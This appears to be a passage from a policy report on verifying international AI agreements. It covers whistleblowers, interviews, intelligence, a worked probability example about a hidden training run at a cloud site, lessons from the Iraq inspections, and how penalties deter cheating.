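Layers can also fail together. Suppose two layers each miss 20% of violations. If their failures are independent, 4% of violations get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But if a single weakness disables both layers in 10% of cases, about 11% get past both, even though each layer still misses 20% overall.

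A small, loyal and closely watched team would weaken several detection methods at once, because it leaves few whistleblowers, few useful interviewees and few people for a spy to recruit. AI that automates engineering would shrink the team further, although Baker and colleagues expect some managers, builders and maintenance workers to remain. An undeclared site would have no taps or sensors. Taps and sensors could also fail together if the same compromised computer analysed the data from both.

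Other weaknesses affect only some of the layers. Training spread over thousands of consumer devices would bypass the technical layers, which monitor AI accelerators, but it would probably need many accomplices. Chip tampering would also have witnesses. A specialist interviewed by Baker and colleagues said many people at a chipmaker would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it needs several approvals and physical tests.

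*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares a good combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice covers the holes in the others. The combination works only if the methods have different weaknesses.

### Whistleblowers

Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and the lists probably leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centres. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 95% (1 − 0.99^300). With 20 people, it would be 18%. The 95% figure is optimistic for a state project, because fear of the same security service could silence all 300 people.

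A state might also block reports. Encrypted messages offer little protection to an employee whose computer is compromised or who works under a camera. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that an agreement require companies to send relevant staff to regular meetings in a building that the verifier has secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that a whistleblower's would not stand out. Suppliers such as TSMC and Amazon's cloud division have around 100,000 employees each, so only those in the most relevant jobs could attend.

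Employees can provide useful evidence without knowing about a violation. An engineer whose team used 2,000 chips in March can tell a verifier that a declaration of 500 is false, even if she has never heard of a secret project. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees check the declarations that concern their own work, on a computer that both sides supervise.

Financial rewards can encourage people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. According to Wasil and colleagues, three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds received $83 million of a $415 million settlement. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would offer the same percentages for reports of chip smuggling. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bill would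 also protect whistleblowers' confidentiality, forbid retaliation and require a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill still needed House approval.

A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was still pending in November 2026. It would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). That might leave out the electricians, builders and equipment suppliers who are most likely to have seen a hidden data centre. For now, people who report an export violation do not automatically get anonymity, a reward or immunity, according to Friling Law's *OFAC And BIS Violations* (2026).

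Rewards can attract false reports as well as true ones. Friling Law notes that some reports come from distributors and agents after disputes over commissions or unpaid invoices. These reports may still be true, but the grudge is a reason to look for supporting documents. Baker and colleagues propose paying rewards only when someone independently confirms the allegation.

Even a low rate of false reports can greatly weaken the evidence a report provides. Suppose 2% of all sites have hidden training, and reports are made about 20% of those sites and 0.5% of innocent ones. A report then raises the probability that a particular site has hidden training from 2% to 45%. If generous rewards increased false reports to 2% of innocent sites and brought in no more true ones, a report would raise the probability to only 17%.

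### Interviews and intelligence

Interviews can expose people who do not intend to report anything. A verifier might ask a cluster manager and a maintenance technician separately how many servers were running in a given week, then compare their answers with the declaration. The two sides would agree on the topics beforehand to protect trade secrets. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

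Intelligence agencies can look for hidden AI work without the operator's cooperation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources as usable within a year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that agencies start with the people and organisations most likely to do prohibited work, then look for unusual hiring or chip rentals. Agencies could also run sting operations, in which an undercover officer offers researchers work on an illegal project. The paper predicts that AI research will be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only physical inputs that are easy to notice, and some research needs few chips.

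An international inspectorate would probably depend on national agencies for intelligence. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies, and states would be reluctant to let an international body spy on them. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on American intelligence to check China and on Chinese intelligence to check the United States, since each has an interest in catching the other. But a rival also has an interest in making accusations, so a third country would still want to see evidence.

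The chip-smuggling investigation of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed shows how hard such claims are to assess from outside. American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset, according to a *New York Times* report recounted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the allegations unfounded (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, The Korea Times, 2026). Even if the officials' conclusion is right, it does not establish where Megaspeed's chips are or who has used them.

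### An illustrative case

Consider an invented example, a 12-megawatt cloud site on an industrial estate. It has room for about 12,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in 24 days at 40% utilisation. The verifier starts with a 2% probability that the site is hiding a training run. It then finds three suspicious signs:

- Sales records show more chips delivered to the site than the operator has declared.
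- The site has more cooling than its declared computers need.
- The operator cannot name enough customers to account for its computing.

To combine the signs, the verifier estimates how many times more often each one occurs at guilty sites than at innocent ones. If half of guilty sites and 10% of innocent sites have unmatched chips, that sign multiplies the odds of guilt by 5. The rates in the table are invented, except the 13% in the last row, which comes from simulations of a site power meter.

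| Evidence | Guilty sites | Innocent sites | Odds multiplied by | Probability of hidden training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 2% |
| Unmatched chips | 50% | 10% | 5 | 9% |
| Excess cooling | 40% | 10% | 4 | 29% |
| Missing customers | 60% | 20% | 3 | 55% |
| A day of power monitoring with no alarm | 13% | 99.9% | 0.13 | 14% |

A 2% probability means odds of 1 to 49. The three signs multiply the odds by 5 × 4 × 3 = 60, giving 60 to 49, which is a probability of 60 ÷ (60 + 49), or 55%. The day without an alarm then reduces the odds to 7.8 to 49, or 14%.

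These results depend heavily on guesswork, because nobody has measured how common hidden training is. The three signs would raise a starting probability of 0.2% to only 11%, but they would raise one of 10% to 87%.

The power monitoring result may be less reassuring than it looks, because it assumes that a guilty site would have been training on the day of the test. If the operator trained on only one day in three, a test on a random day would miss 71% of guilty sites, and the probability of guilt would fall only to 47%. An operator that knew the test date in advance could pause training until the test was over.

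The calculation also assumes that the three signs are independent, but they could easily have one innocent cause. An operator that is about to expand might have new chips it has not declared because they are still in boxes, extra cooling ready for those chips, and customers who have not yet moved in.

If the signs were independent, all three would appear together at 12% of guilty sites and only 0.2% of innocent ones. But if 2% of innocent sites were in the middle of such an expansion and had all three signs, the signs would appear together at a little over 2% of innocent sites. They would then multiply the odds of guilt by less than 6 instead of 60, and the probability of guilt would be about 10% instead of 55%. The day of power monitoring would lower it to about 1.5%.

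The verifier should therefore look for evidence that distinguishes an expansion from a hidden run, such as a dated building contract or a room full of sealed boxes. A fourth sign that fits both explanations, such as a larger grid connection, adds very little.

### Iraq, 2002–2003

The search for banned weapons in Iraq shows what can happen when analysts count related evidence several times. The initial suspicion was reasonable because inspectors had uncovered a large secret nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq had repeatedly lied to them.

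In 2001, American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were more likely to be for artillery rockets, which Iraq had made from similar tubes. The tubes were dual-use, and their specifications alone did not settle the argument.

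Iraq's accounts were also incomplete. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons without keeping proper records, so inspectors could not account for weapons that no longer existed. Inspectors would face the same problem if a data centre scrapped old chips without recording their disposal.

Other evidence only appeared independent. American officials cited several sources for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, but a US presidential commission found in 2005 that nearly all the information had come from one defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up.

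Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA told the UN Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. It also reported that documents about a supposed uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

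The inspections had reached the right conclusion about the nuclear programme, but the governments that went to war gave it too little weight. Some officials treated the absence of evidence as a sign of good concealment. No inspection can disprove a suspicion like this, so a verifier should decide beforehand which findings would lower its estimate of the chance that something is hidden, and by how much.

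### Matching the response to the evidence

A probability does not by itself tell a verifier what to do. A response is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent at a guilty site outweighs the harm it is likely to do to an innocent one. If p is the probability of guilt, B the harm prevented and C the cost to an innocent operator, the verifier should act when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p > C ÷ (B + C).

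The table applies this rule to the 12-megawatt site, with invented costs.

| Response | Cost if the site is innocent | Harm prevented if it is guilty | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for records | $20,000 | $1 million | 2% |
| Add a power meter | $300,000 | $5 million | 6% |
| Inspect the site | $3 million | $10 million | 23% |
| Restrict its supply of chips | $60 million | $20 million | 75% |
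| Make the suspicion public | $80 million | $10 million | 89% |

At a 55% probability of hidden AI capability, the verifier should ask for an inspection but not cut off the site's supplies. At 14%, it should keep metering the site and ask for records. At 1.5%, it could end the inquiry.

**Asking for records** takes little effort and is often sufficient. Invoices, building contracts and customer agreements would quickly support or undermine the expansion story. Baker and colleagues cite arms-control research that recommends a permanent commission of experts to deal with such questions before they become disputes. But a 24-day training run could finish before a 30-day deadline for answers.

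**Adding a meter** gives the verifier evidence that doesn't come from the operator. Ideally each hall would have its own.

**Inspecting a suspected site** can reveal things that records cannot, such as whether the unmatched chips are in boxes or running. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, six of the eight international proposals they compared include challenge inspections, which a verifier requests because it suspects a particular site. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed them since 1997, but no member requested one in the first 25 years. Governments may fear the embarrassment of finding nothing, or a retaliatory request. Less dramatic inspections might be used more often. For example, when the IAEA has ambiguous findings at a nuclear plant, it commonly recounts all the material there. A verifier could similarly recount every chip.

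An operator may refuse an inspection to protect its customers, so a refusal does not prove guilt. If 80% of guilty operators and 20% of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal multiplies the odds of guilt by 4, which raises a 14% probability to 39%.

If a violation would be very dangerous, the verifier could demand that the operator switch the chips off during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, a week's pause would cost this site about $4 million in lost rent. Baker and colleagues regard pauses as an emergency measure.

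**Restricting supply** does not affect the chips already on the site, and the damage to an innocent company may be permanent. On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The listing came after a long investigation, but without a public finding about where Megaspeed's chips had gone.

Restrictions on a whole class of companies need no evidence against any one of them, so they affect more innocent firms. The department's rule on remote access to chips, issued the same month, also limited which companies could have advanced chips made without a licence. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Holland & Knight expected immediate disruption for chip designers in Israel that did not already have approval.

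**Making a suspicion public** can bring in witnesses and pressure an operator that refuses to answer. It can also expose the source of the evidence, warn the operator and ruin an innocent company. Publicity makes sense only when the verifier can publish evidence that others can check. Otherwise the operator will deny the accusation and outsiders will be unable to tell who is right.

### When detection deters

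The deterrence condition that Cankaya uses for random checks applies to any method of detection:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

Detection leads to a penalty only if somebody investigates and proves the case. Suppose secret training is worth $50 million to a company and the chance of detection is 87%. If every detection led to a penalty, any penalty above about $57 million should deter the company. If investigators follow up only 30% of alarms and prove half of those cases, the chance of a penalty falls to 13% (0.87 × 0.3 × 0.5), and the penalty has to exceed about $380 million.

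Few penalties are that large. The Commerce Department's export-control penalties totaled $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. One settlement, with the equipment maker Applied Materials, was for $252 million. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that too many businesses had treated the controls as "a cost of doing business". He said this had changed, but his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked for an enforcement budget of $301 million, up from $122 million. On the figures above, following up every alarm instead of 30% of them would reduce the necessary penalty from $380 million to about $115 million, so hiring investigators might deter more cheating than improving the detector would.

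Fines are unlikely to deter a state that expects a short lead in AI to bring a lasting military advantage. If it values that lead at $100 billion, an 87% chance of detection would deter it only if the penalty exceeded $115 billion.

Early detection helps because the verifier may be able to stop the run before the cheater gains anything. The cheater then keeps the gain only if nobody detects the run, and the condition becomes

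chance of detection × penalty > (1 − chance of detection) × gain.

The necessary penalty falls from $115 billion to about $15 billion. At the 12-megawatt site, the verifier would have to detect and stop the run within 24 days. After that, the operator could copy the finished model elsewhere, and shutting down the site would not remove it.

The operator also has to believe it will be caught if it cheats. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some verification methods, so that experts can test them and both sides can trust them, and keeping others secret, so that a cheater can never be sure it has defeated them all. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, because otherwise an operator could split a large violation into small ones, each with a plausible excuse.

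The threat of a penalty must be credible too. Penalties against a state include sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees and, in extreme cases, cyber or military attacks. All of them also hurt the countries that use them. If a state thinks there is only an even chance that other countries will follow through, the $15 billion penalty has to double to $30 billion.
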